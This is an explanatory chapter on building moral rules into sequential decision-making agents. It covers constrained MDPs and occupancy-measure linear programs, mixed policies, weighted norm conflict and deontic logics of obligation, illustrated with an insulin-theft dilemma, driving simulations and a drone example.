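Some requirements can't be expressed as rewards, however much of the past the state contains, because they concern probabilities rather than single histories. Suppose that Carla's risk of death must be at most 0.1 and that Hal should have the best chance of survival within that limit. If random choice is allowed, the best policy is to take the insulin at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise to wait throughout. Carla's risk is then exactly 0.1 and Hal's is 0.604. A weighted sum of the two risks makes this policy optimal only if Carla's death counts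 2.36 times as much as Hal's, and at that weight always taking the insulin and never taking it are equally good. Recording more of the past wouldn't help, because in any one history Hal either takes the insulin or doesn't, and the record doesn't show how likely he was to take it. To enforce the limit, the designer has to state it separately, as a constraint on the policy.

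## Moral rules as constraints on the policy

If a designer states a moral rule as a separate constraint, the reward only has to measure how well the machine does its job. The machine follows whichever policy does the job best among those that satisfy the rule. A policy that breaks the rule is excluded however well it does the job, whereas if a single reward covers both job performance and harm, a large enough gain can outweigh any harm.

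Some earlier machines used an ethical governor, a separate component that checks each action against moral rules just before the machine performs it. Because a governor checks only the next action, it can let a car turn onto a road where the rules forbid every available speed. Testing the whole policy in advance prevents that turn.

### Ethically compliant systems

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, divide the machine's problem into three parts:

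- The decision-making model $D$, usually an MDP, describes the task and contains no moral information.
- The ethical context $\mathcal{E}$ contains the facts that the moral test needs, such as a list of forbidden states.
- The moral principle $\rho$ is the test itself, a function that labels each policy moral or immoral.

The optimal moral policy $\pi^*_\rho$ is the solution of

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi),$$

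and the optimal amoral policy $\pi^*$ is the solution without the test. The price of morality is the largest difference between their values in any state:

$$\psi = \max_{s} \big|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s)\big|.$$

The insulin case fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because its reward already counts deaths. Suppose that Hal's task is to keep people alive and that the moral rule forbids theft. The optimal amoral policy is to take the insulin at once, worth −5, and the optimal moral policy is to wait throughout, worth −8.4. These values differ by 3.4 at the start and by 1 if Hal is still alive after an hour (−5 against −6). The price of morality is the larger difference, 3.4. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) uses the largest difference because an average could hide a heavy loss in a few states.

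A yes-or-no test suits right and wrong better than a reward does, because right and wrong don't come in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish them from good and bad, which do. But they treat right and wrong as properties of actions, whereas a moral principle applies to a whole policy. The verdict on an action can differ from the verdict on a policy that selects it only some of the time.

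### The linear program

Working backwards with the Bellman equation is not enough when a limit applies to the policy as a whole. If Hal's total chance of stealing must stay below some figure, whether he may steal in the second hour depends on how likely he was to steal in the first. Svegliato and colleagues therefore solve for all states together, using occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less if the problem uses discounting.

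The insulin case needs only four of these numbers. Let $w_0$ and $t_0$ be the expected number of times that Hal waits and takes the insulin at the start, and $w_1$ and $t_1$ the same for the second hour. He makes exactly one choice at the start, and he reaches the second choice only if he waits and survives, which has probability 0.4. This gives two equations:

$$w_0 + t_0 = 1, \qquad w_1 + t_1 = 0.4\,w_0.$$

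An hour's wait has an average reward of −6 and a theft has −5, so the expected value of the policy is

$$-6w_0 - 5t_0 - 6w_1 - 5t_1.$$

Any four numbers that satisfy the equations and aren't negative describe a policy. For example, Hal's probability of stealing at the start is $t_0/(w_0+t_0)$. The general version is

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a'} \mu(s',a') = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0,$$

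where $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The equation means that the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Everything in the problem is a weighted sum of the unknowns, which makes it a linear program, and standard software solves linear programs efficiently.

The moral rule is an extra condition on $\mu$. In the insulin case, the expected number of thefts is $t_0 + t_1$, so a ban on theft is the condition $t_0 + t_1 = 0$. The only solution is then $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 0.4$, with a value of −6 − 2.4 = −8.4. Svegliato and colleagues argue that any moral principle can be written as such a condition. If the condition is also a weighted sum, the problem is still a linear program. Otherwise it requires nonlinear methods, which they suggest for utilitarian and Kantian principles.

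### Forbidden states, duties and exemplars

Svegliato and colleagues give three moral principles, each with the name of an ethical theory.

**Divine command theory.** The ethical context is a set $F$ of forbidden states, and a policy passes if it never has any chance of entering one:

$$\rho_F(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S,\, f \in F} \big(P(s,\pi(s),f) = 0\big).$$

In the linear program this becomes $P(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0$ for every state, action and forbidden state. If $F$ contains the four results of theft, Hal has to wait throughout. The test rules out even the smallest risk of reaching a forbidden state, which causes problems of its own. It also leaves out the source of moral authority, which is what distinguishes divine command theory. A list of forbidden states works the same way whether it comes from scripture or the highway code. Because the list contains only prohibitions, a designer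 has to express a command to rescue someone as a ban on states in which the machine has failed to do so.

**Prima facie duties.** The context is a set $\Delta$ of duties, a penalty $\varphi(\delta, s)$ for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$, and a tolerance $\tau$. A policy passes if its expected total penalty is within the tolerance:

$$\rho_\Delta(\pi) = \Big(\sum_{s} d(s)\,J^{\pi}(s) \le \tau\Big), \qquad J^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s),s')\Big[\sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \varphi(\delta,s') + J^{\pi}(s')\Big],$$

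where $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the machine neglects in $s'$. The condition on $\mu$ is

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \varphi(\delta,s') \le \tau.$$

The philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed this theory, held that a weightier duty overrides a lesser one when the two conflict. In this version, the task can also override a duty. For example, a car may neglect its duty to drive carefully just to arrive sooner, as long as the total penalty stays within the tolerance.

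**Virtue ethics.** The context is a set $M$ of moral trajectories, which are records of what exemplary agents did. A policy passes if, in every state, some exemplar took the same action in the same state:

$$\rho_M(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S} \alpha(s,\pi(s)), \qquad \alpha(s,a) = \exists\, m \in M,\ i:\ \big(s = m(s_i) \land a = m(a_i)\big).$$

The linear program requires $\mu(s,a) \le 1$ for actions that match an exemplar and $\mu(s,a) \le 0$ for all others. If the machine can return to a state many times, the bound of 1 has to be raised, or it will restrict approved actions too.

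Copying what a virtuous person does leaves out their motives and judgement, which are most of what virtue ethics is about. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate a similar distinction with a donor who gives to a medical charity because most doctors have brown eyes. The donor does what a good person would do but doesn't respond fittingly to the situation. The test also compares one action at a time, so a policy can combine actions from different exemplars. Suppose one exemplar borrows money and repays it on payday, while another never borrows and spends their pay on themselves. If the state doesn't record the debt, a machine can borrow like the first and then spend its pay like the second, leaving the loan unpaid.

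Svegliato and colleagues describe these principles as simplifications and suggest requiring several at once when the people affected disagree. Combining principles is also useful for a single set of rules, because a limit on the total penalty can't rule out a violation completely. With a tolerance of 0.5, a penalty of 1,000 still allows one violation in 2,000 runs, whereas adding the violation to the list of forbidden states excludes it. A moral test can also be a formula in a logic of obligation. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses this kind of test.

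### When the best policy is a coin toss

Suppose Hal has a single duty not to steal, with a penalty of 1 and a tolerance of 0.5. The condition is then $t_0 + t_1 \le 0.5$. Replacing a wait with a theft improves the expected value by 3.4 at the start but only by 1 in the second hour, so the best solution uses the whole tolerance at the start. This gives $t_0 = 0.5$, $w_0 = 0.5$, $w_1 = 0.2$ and $t_1 = 0$, with a value of −2.5 − 3 − 1.2 = −6.7. Hal therefore tosses a coin, takes the insulin at once if it lands heads, and waits throughout if tails.

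| Policy | Expected thefts | Expected value | Hal dies | Carla dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take at once with probability 0.5, otherwise wait | 0.5 | −6.7 | 0.545 | 0.125 |
| Wait an hour, then take | 0.4 | −8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Wait throughout | 0 | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 |

Mixed policies are normal under constraints. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves for a broad class of problems that, with $N$ constraints, some mixture of $N+1$ ordinary policies is optimal. With one constraint, some mixture of two policies is therefore optimal. Typically, one of the two would exceed the constraint's limit if used alone, and the other would stay below it.

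A designer can require a policy without random choices, but this has drawbacks. The best such policy within Hal's limit is to wait an hour and then take the insulin. It is 1.3 worse than the coin toss, and it meets the limit only because Hal usually dies before he can steal. McMahan (2024) also reports, in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, that finding the best non-random policy is NP-hard in general, but gives an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best value as the user likes.

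Svegliato and colleagues mention that one way to obtain a policy from the linear program's solution is to always take the action with the highest occupancy measure in each state. This is unsafe when the solution is random. If Hal's tolerance were 0.6, the program would have him steal at the start with probability 0.6, and this method would make the theft certain.

Whether a moral decision may depend on a random choice is disputed. Kolker and colleagues rule it out, and McMahan illustrates what can go wrong with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In medicine, people often prefer a policy without random choices even if it is somewhat worse, according to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022).

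*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries with the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, which holds that when more people deserve a good than can receive it, giving each of them a chance respects every claim. Many people seem to agree. In the kidney allocation experiments reported in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), most participants preferred to flip a coin when they had the option.

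These arguments support a lottery between people with claims to the same thing, and Hal's coin is not quite that. Its odds come from the tolerance, so if the designer lowers the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.3, Hal's chance of getting the insulin falls from 50% to 30%, although neither his need nor Carla's has changed. The model also doesn't settle whether the theft itself is wrong. It labels the policy moral, but if theft is wrong in Hal's situation, it is still wrong after heads, and if it is justified, he has no reason to wait after tails. A random policy is defensible if the designer can justify its odds by what Hal and Carla are each owed, and picking a tolerance for convenience doesn't do that.

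Random choice is one result of a wider problem with limits on averages. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can drive through a tunnel with an even chance of being rocky. Rocks cause 10 units of damage, and the expected damage must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage is 8 if it detects rocks and 2 if it doesn't. These average 5, so a policy of always driving through meets the limit. Under this policy, the rover enters the tunnel even after detecting rocks, when a safer tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction, and it can happen without any random choices.

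Their remedy is to apply the limit again after every observation and action, counting the expected damage so far as well as what is still to come. If any policy meets this stricter requirement, at least one of the best policies makes no random choices. But for Hal, the remedy removes the tolerance as well as the random choice. Once he has decided to steal, the number of thefts is 1, so an allowance of half a theft permits none and he has to wait throughout. The same happens under what McMahan calls an almost-sure constraint, which limits the total in every possible history instead of the average, because each history contains a whole number of thefts.

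### Driving simulations and a study of seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues tested their three principles on a simulated car that had to cross a city. On each road, pedestrian traffic was light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. The reward was based on journey time, so the price of morality is roughly the extra time as a percentage:

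| Principle | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden states | No speeding, and below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
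| Exemplars | Cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Exemplars | Cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The second and sixth rows are identical, although one represents divine command theory and the other virtue ethics. Under both, the car's best speed is the limit when there are few pedestrians and 10 mph below it when there are many. The settings affected the results more than the choice of theory did. On the second task, the loss from following exemplars rose from 22.35% to 94.43% when the exemplars also avoided highways and places with many students, such as the school.

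With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes drove above the speed limit on its first road, at random, because the tolerance allowed some extra penalty. This randomness is like Hal's coin toss, except that the car gains only time. The simulation didn't include collisions, so it measured how much each rule delayed the driver but not how much safer it made anyone else.

In the second test, seven experts in planning and robotics each programmed the car twice, in random order, once by editing the reward and once by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance. The car was allowed at most one minor violation per trip on average, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. Minor violations were speeding in light pedestrian traffic and driving at the speed limit in heavy traffic. With duties, every policy was the fastest possible and had exactly one expected violation. With edited rewards, most policies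 either broke the limit on violations or were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

A sample of seven people is weak evidence about developers in general. The difference in average time adds up to 147 minutes across the group, so one or two people who got stuck on the reward could account for all of it. The requirement also favoured duties, because "at most once on average" is already a total penalty with a tolerance. Meeting such a limit exactly usually takes a random policy, while an edited reward always has a best policy without random choices, which will generally have more or fewer violations than the limit. The exactness of the results with duties therefore comes from the mathematics and is little evidence of ease of use. The experts were also given the moral requirements, and agreeing on them may be the hardest part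 in practice.

In 2023, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett knew of no ethical decision-making system of this general kind in real-world use. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers document what a moral test omits. For example, if a car's rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife, the developers should tell the owner in the manual.

### Weighing norms that conflict

A test with a fixed limit doesn't help when every option breaks some rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let the machine suspend rules for a penalty. They write each norm in linear temporal logic and give it a weight. Software turns each norm into an automaton that tracks whether events so far are consistent with the norm, and combines the automata with the MDP. At every step, the machine chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a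 norm freezes its automaton for that step and adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for a policy with the lowest expected total penalty, using a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

They tested this on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
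| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

When a puddle would damage the robot, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate. The total penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming up the water. When broken glass could injure someone who walks into the room with probability 0.125, the penalty for leaving it for a single step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums up the glass despite the damage to itself.

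In another version the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Interrupting the call has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever has a penalty of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass. If the discount factor were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would do better to vacuum. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. The time and memory their method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms.

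Svegliato and colleagues object that this approach can't guarantee ethical behaviour, because it uses numerical weights for both the task and the norms. The objection is fair in the case of the vacuum cleaner, whose cleaning task is the norm with the lowest weight. But their own version of prima facie duties also adds up weighted penalties, so one serious neglect can count as much as many small ones. The main difference is that their version requires the total to stay within a limit, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz minimise it. Without discounting, giving Hal a norm against theft with weight $w$ is equivalent to including the theft penalty in the reward.

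A newer alternative is to rank the norms strictly. *MoralityGym* scores a policy from 0 to 1 on each norm and combines the scores with weights that rise steeply with rank. In its main example, a trolley will kill five people unless a robot diverts it towards three others or pushes one bystander in front of it. If avoiding direct personal harm ranks above minimising deaths, the weights are 200 and 1. Diverting the trolley then scores 0.997, doing nothing scores 0.995 and pushing the bystander scores 0.004. This is the intended order, but saving two more lives raises the score by only 0.002, which is easy to miss when scores are rounded.

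### When no policy passes

Svegliato and colleagues call a system unrealizable if no policy satisfies its moral principle. If Hal's forbidden states are those in which anyone is dead, every policy fails, because he may die whatever he does. Under the formula for forbidden states, a single state without a safe action fails every policy, even if the machine would never reach that state. The condition in the linear program is more lenient, because it ignores states that the policy never visits. The exemplar formula can also fail every policy, since no action passes in a state that no exemplar ever faced.

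The type of principle also affects whether any policy is permitted. In their follow-up work on moral communities, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein simulated cars merging into a single lane. A utilitarian test, which requires an action close to the best total for all drivers, always permitted at least one policy, because some action always has the highest total. A test based on the Golden Rule forbids the car from worsening any one driver's prospects by more than a set tolerance. In a version with an added risk of accidents, no policy passed this test at tolerances below 0.5. In the insulin case, stealing lowers Carla's expected value by 2.5, so the Golden Rule test would forbid it at any tolerance below 2.5.

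Nashed and colleagues think it is an advantage that the method can fail to return a policy, because failure makes developers ask whether a machine should be doing the job. A utilitarian test never prompts that question, even if its best policy is too dangerous to use. Kolker and colleagues see this as a defect and prefer a method that always returns the least objectionable policy. A developer can also get such a policy from the linear program by minimising the total penalty instead of limiting it. If each death carries a penalty, this policy has Hal take the insulin at once.

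Both sides have a point, but at different stages. Before developers build the machine, it is useful for them to know that no policy is permissible, because they can still add an action, such as asking Carla, or decide not to build it. Once the machine is in Hal's position, it can't avoid having a policy. If it does nothing because no policy is permissible, it is following the policy of waiting throughout, which leads to more expected deaths than either of Hal's other two original policies.

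## Obligations stated in a deontic logic

A constraint on a policy describes how a machine will behave, for example that it will never enter a forbidden state, but not what the machine ought to do. The difference matters once something has gone wrong. Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas have developed a version of it for MDPs, so that software can check whether a machine has a given obligation.

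### Will, can and ought

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements about a self-driving car. The car *will* change lanes, perhaps because it skids. It *can* change lanes, whether or not it does. It *sees to it that* it changes lanes, which means the change is its own doing. It *ought* to change lanes, which may be true even if it never does.

Temporal logic has no operator for obligation. Suppose a designer writes "the car ought to stop at the sign" as "in every possible course of events, the car stops at the sign". This formula leaves no possibility that the car breaks the obligation. If the car does drive past the sign, that fact contradicts the formula, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the car should now speed up.

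Engineers usually avoid this problem by keeping the "ought" outside the formula. They write "the car stops" and treat a car that doesn't stop as faulty. This is enough for many purposes, but it can't express a duty that arises because the car has violated another one.

### Seeing to it that

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas started from a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which describes time as a tree. Each branching point is a moment at which an agent chooses, and each complete branch is a history. An action is the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has taken it. In the insulin case, taking the insulin at the start is a set of four histories, one for each result of the theft. Waiting during the first hour is a set of seven, because Hal may die, or survive and then choose again.

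An agent sees to it that $A$ if $A$ is true in every history in the action it takes. This is written $[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A]$, where $\alpha$ is the agent and the "c" stands for the philosopher Brian Chellas. By taking the insulin, Hal sees to it that a theft occurs. He doesn't see to it that he survives, because he dies in two of the four histories. If he waits for an hour, he doesn't even see to it that Carla survives, because he may still rob her in the second hour. A stricter, deliberative version also requires that $A$ could have been false, which rules out inevitable outcomes.

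The stricter version is useful for testing rules about responsibility. Intel's Mobileye division has proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which a self-driving car must avoid only accidents that would involve it. A car that brakes repeatedly for no reason can cause a crash between two cars behind it. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's formalisation of the rules, the car may refrain from refraining from causing such a crash. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so the rules permit the car to cause accidents that do not involve it.

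Under Horty's rule for obligation, an agent ought to see to whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. One action is better than another if, whatever other agents do, its worst history is at least as good as the other's best, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action is better.

Like the rules of Grandi and colleagues, this one ignores probability, so it often imposes no useful obligations. Hal's histories range from 0 to −20 whether he takes the insulin or waits, so both actions are optimal and he has no obligation to do either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found a similar result when they checked a published controller for motorway driving. The car had no obligation never to collide, because another driver could hit it from almost any state and no action could guarantee otherwise.

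### Obligations from expected value

Expected Act Utilitarian logic replaces Horty's comparison of best and worst cases with expected value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), build the tree by unrolling an MDP. The first moment is the starting state, each later visit to a state is a new moment, and the value of a history is its total reward, usually discounted. The quality of an action $K$ is

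$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} \Pr(m')\,\max_{K'} Q(K'),$$

where $\Pr(m')$ is the probability that $K$ leads to the moment $m'$, and $K'$ ranges over the actions available there. When no choices remain, the quality of an action is the average value of its histories. This is the Bellman equation in another notation, so the optimal actions in the logic are the optimal actions in the MDP. For Hal at the start, taking the insulin has quality −5 and waiting has −8.

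The formula $\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A]$ means that $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $A$. It is true if every action with the highest quality guarantees $A$. In an uncertain world an agent can guarantee very few outcomes, but it can guarantee their probabilities, so $A$ is usually a PCTL formula. Hal can't guarantee that he will live, but he can guarantee himself a 0.75 chance of living. According to the logic, he ought to do so:

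$$\otimes[\mathit{Hal}\ \mathit{cstit}: \mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.75}[\mathrm{G}\,\lnot\mathit{hal\_dead}]].$$

The same definition yields some very odd obligations. Taking the insulin also guarantees that Carla has a 0.25 chance of dying, so Hal ought to see to it that her chance of dying is at least 0.25. Most people would call this a harmful side effect of doing his duty, not part of the duty. The logic can't make that distinction, because it defines an obligation as anything that all the optimal actions guarantee, including harmful side effects.

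Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove several general laws. An agent can always do what it ought to do. An obligation to ensure two things together is equivalent to an obligation to ensure each of them. No agent ought to ensure both $A$ and its opposite, and no two agents have obligations that conflict in this way. These laws rule out moral dilemmas. For example, the logic cannot express the view that Hal ought to save his life, that he ought not to steal, and that he will wrong somebody whatever he does, because the action with the higher quality determines his obligations. In a survey of Horty's logic in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, Shea-Blymyer (2021) counts the inability to express true dilemmas as a flaw.

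### Obligations over a whole policy

An obligation of this first kind concerns only the next action. Suppose that Hal's hourly risk is 0.2, so his best policy is to wait throughout. The formula for "Hal ought never to steal" is still false, because waiting for the first hour doesn't guarantee that he won't steal in the second.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore add strategic obligations, which they define by assuming that the agent will keep following its optimal policy. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure $A$ if every optimal policy ensures it. If the hourly risk is 0.2, Hal has a strategic obligation never to steal.

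Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The shortest route passes over a children's playground. The designers want the drone to have this obligation:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: \mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.75}[\lnot\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{playground}]].$$

In English, the formula means "The drone ought to follow a policy which ensures that, with probability at least 0.75, it never flies over the playground." Here $\alpha$ is the drone, $\otimes$ is "ought", *s-stit* is "follow a policy which ensures", and $\lnot\mathrm{F}$ is "never". Without $\otimes$, the formula would mean only that the drone has such a policy available.

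### Checking an obligation

To check a strategic obligation in an MDP, the software takes three steps:

1. It finds the optimal policy by value iteration.
2. It deletes every action that this policy doesn't use, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. It passes the chain and the PCTL formula to Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM. The machine has the obligation if the formula is true.

In the insulin case, the first step selects taking the insulin at once and the second deletes waiting. The third step then gives these answers:

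| Hal ought to ensure that | Probability under the optimal policy | Does he have the obligation? |
|---|---|---|
| he survives with probability at least 0.7 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Carla survives with probability at least 0.9 | 0.75 | No |
| he never steals, with probability 1 | 0 | No |
| he steals, with probability 1 | 1 | Yes |

The program keeps only one optimal policy, although the definition refers to all of them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this for simplicity and note that a fuller version could check them all. The shortcut can produce false obligations. If Hal's risk were exactly at the break-even point of about 29% an hour, he would have no obligation either way under the definition, but the program would report a duty to steal or a duty not to, depending on how it broke the tie.

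The method is fast enough for fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested it on the cart-pole problem, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. Their approximate model of the problem had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and over three million transitions. They tested 20 formulas, such as one about the probability that the pole ever reaches an extreme angle. In the seven cases they report, checking an obligation took 20 to 25 seconds, while checking whether *any* policy could ensure the same thing took 47 to 63 seconds. Checking an obligation was probably faster because deleting the unused actions leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions. The test is evidence only about speed, since the cart-pole problem involves no moral decisions.

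The difference between what an agent does and what it ought to do motivated deontic logic. A machine that follows its optimal policy exactly meets every obligation the check can find, because the check derives those obligations from that policy. A machine with a faulty controller or a badly learned policy, however, may fail to meet obligations that its reward gives it.

### Changing a policy that fails

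The drone fails the check because the best policy for its reward almost always crosses the playground. The reward is 10 points for each step at the hospital and −1 for each step elsewhere. Designers could adjust the reward, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy instead.

They describe a policy by the probability of each action in each state. The drone has four actions in each of 16 states, so its policy consists of 64 numbers. The wind sends it in an unintended direction 30% of the time. For any policy, software can calculate two gradients. One gives the change in the 64 numbers that would most quickly raise the probability of avoiding the playground, and the other does the same for expected utility. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare three ways of searching for a better policy:

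- Line search mixes the safest policy with the most rewarding one in 100 different proportions and keeps the best mixture that meets the threshold.
- The averaged-gradient method repeatedly moves the policy in the average of the two directions.
- The alternating method follows the gradient for avoiding the playground while the policy is below the threshold, and the gradient for utility while it is above.

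| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the reward alone | Near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | Near 1 | About 110 |
| Averaged gradients | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating gradients | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

In this test, line search found no acceptable mixture better than the safest policy itself. Utility fell as soon as the safest policy was mixed with the other one, and it recovered only after the mixtures had violated the threshold. Averaging doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach the threshold, although here it went well past it.

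The alternating method has the highest utility of the three because it uses all the permitted risk, as Hal's coin toss does under a tolerance of 0.5. Compared with averaging, it raises the chance of flying biohazardous material over a playground from almost nothing to about one in four. In return, the drone gains roughly what it earns from one step at the hospital. This is an improvement only if the designers are indifferent to any risk below 0.25. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the threshold for illustration and recommend basing a real one on a risk analysis. The probability also oscillates around the threshold during the search, so the designers have to check the final policy.

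A more complicated obligation lets the drone cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: \mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.75}[\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{playground}] \to \mathrm{P}_{>0.9}[\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{checkpoint}]].$$

There are two ways to satisfy this formula, so the researchers found a policy for each and kept the better one. Avoiding the playground gave a utility of almost 120, and visiting the checkpoint gave less than 40. The formula is weaker than it looks, because a drone can satisfy it by crossing the playground with probability 0.74 and never visiting the checkpoint, or by visiting the checkpoint only after crossing.

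The figure for the checkpoint is low because the policy depends only on the present state. Such a policy can't behave differently once the inspection is over, so the drone can't take the short route afterwards. A switching policy solves this by following one set of instructions until some event and another set after it. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, prove that such policies are sufficient for optimality in a related class of problems, and find the best one with a linear program. In their problems both the goal and the safety rule are temporal formulas, so there is no separate reward.

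### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas's 2025 algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the PCTL formula and visits the states in turn. In each state, it discards the actions that would make the probability of satisfying the formula too low, then switches to the most valuable remaining action if this improves the policy. It stops when a full pass through the states leaves the policy unchanged.

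They prove that the final policy satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, meaning that changing the action in any single state would either lower the policy's value or break the rule. A better policy that differs in several states may still exist. In a four-state model, the algorithm found the best permitted policy, worth 71.05. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best permitted policy was worth 78.71.

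Making some random changes can free the algorithm from a poor local optimum. For a harder formula, in which the robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting. With random changes the algorithm is certain to visit the best policy eventually, but Makarova and Abbas admit that this is little more than brute force.

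A more serious problem with the guarantee is that the formula limits a probability over the whole course of events, but the published algorithm applies that limit separately in each state, which can be too strict. Suppose that Hal must avoid stealing with probability at least 0.5. Waiting an hour and then taking the insulin satisfies this, because he steals with probability only 0.4. But the algorithm starts with the policy of always waiting, and when it evaluates theft in the second hour, the probability of avoiding theft from that point is 0. It therefore rejects the change and keeps a policy worth −8.4 instead of one worth −8.

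The algorithm can also be too lenient. Suppose that a robot must deliver medicine with probability at least 0.8, and that the first half of its route succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever it does. For the second half, it can take a safe corridor that always works or a more rewarding one that works with probability 0.85. The safe corridor keeps the overall probability of delivery at 0.8, which satisfies the rule. But the algorithm will accept the more rewarding one, because 0.85 is above 0.8, and the overall probability will fall to 0.68. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policy in their experiments, and anyone who uses the algorithm should do the same.

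Finding a policy for an arbitrary PCTL formula is computationally hard, and no algorithm can do it in every case if policies may depend on the past, according to *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025). Even in restricted versions of the problem, a policy can require memory and random choices, and Makarova and Abbas allow neither. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications* also shows that local checks are enough for a broad class of safety formulas if the designer first enlarges the MDP in a suitable way.

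### After a duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that arises because an agent has broken another obligation. Shea-Blymyer discusses a standard example in which holiday cottages must not have a fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white.

Horty's logic includes conditional obligations, which compare only the histories in which the condition is true. Suppose that, for a property owner, having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to have no fence, because that option has the highest value. Among the options with a fence, the white one is best, so if there is a fence, it ought to be white. Both obligations hold, and the second still applies when the owner ignores the first.

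The method fails if a fence is unavoidable. Every action then guarantees a fence, so the logic implies that the owner ought to ensure there is one, and the original obligation disappears. People don't reason like this, since they can say that something ought not to be so even when nobody can change it. Shea-Blymyer regards this mismatch as another flaw in the logic.

In an MDP, an optimal policy specifies an action even in the states that a well-behaved machine would avoid, so the software can look up what the machine ought to do there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this by giving the windy drone a high reward at the checkpoint, which created a duty to reach the checkpoint on its next move with probability at least 0.7. They then forced it north towards the playground instead, and checked that it now had a duty to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6, so that it could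 try again.

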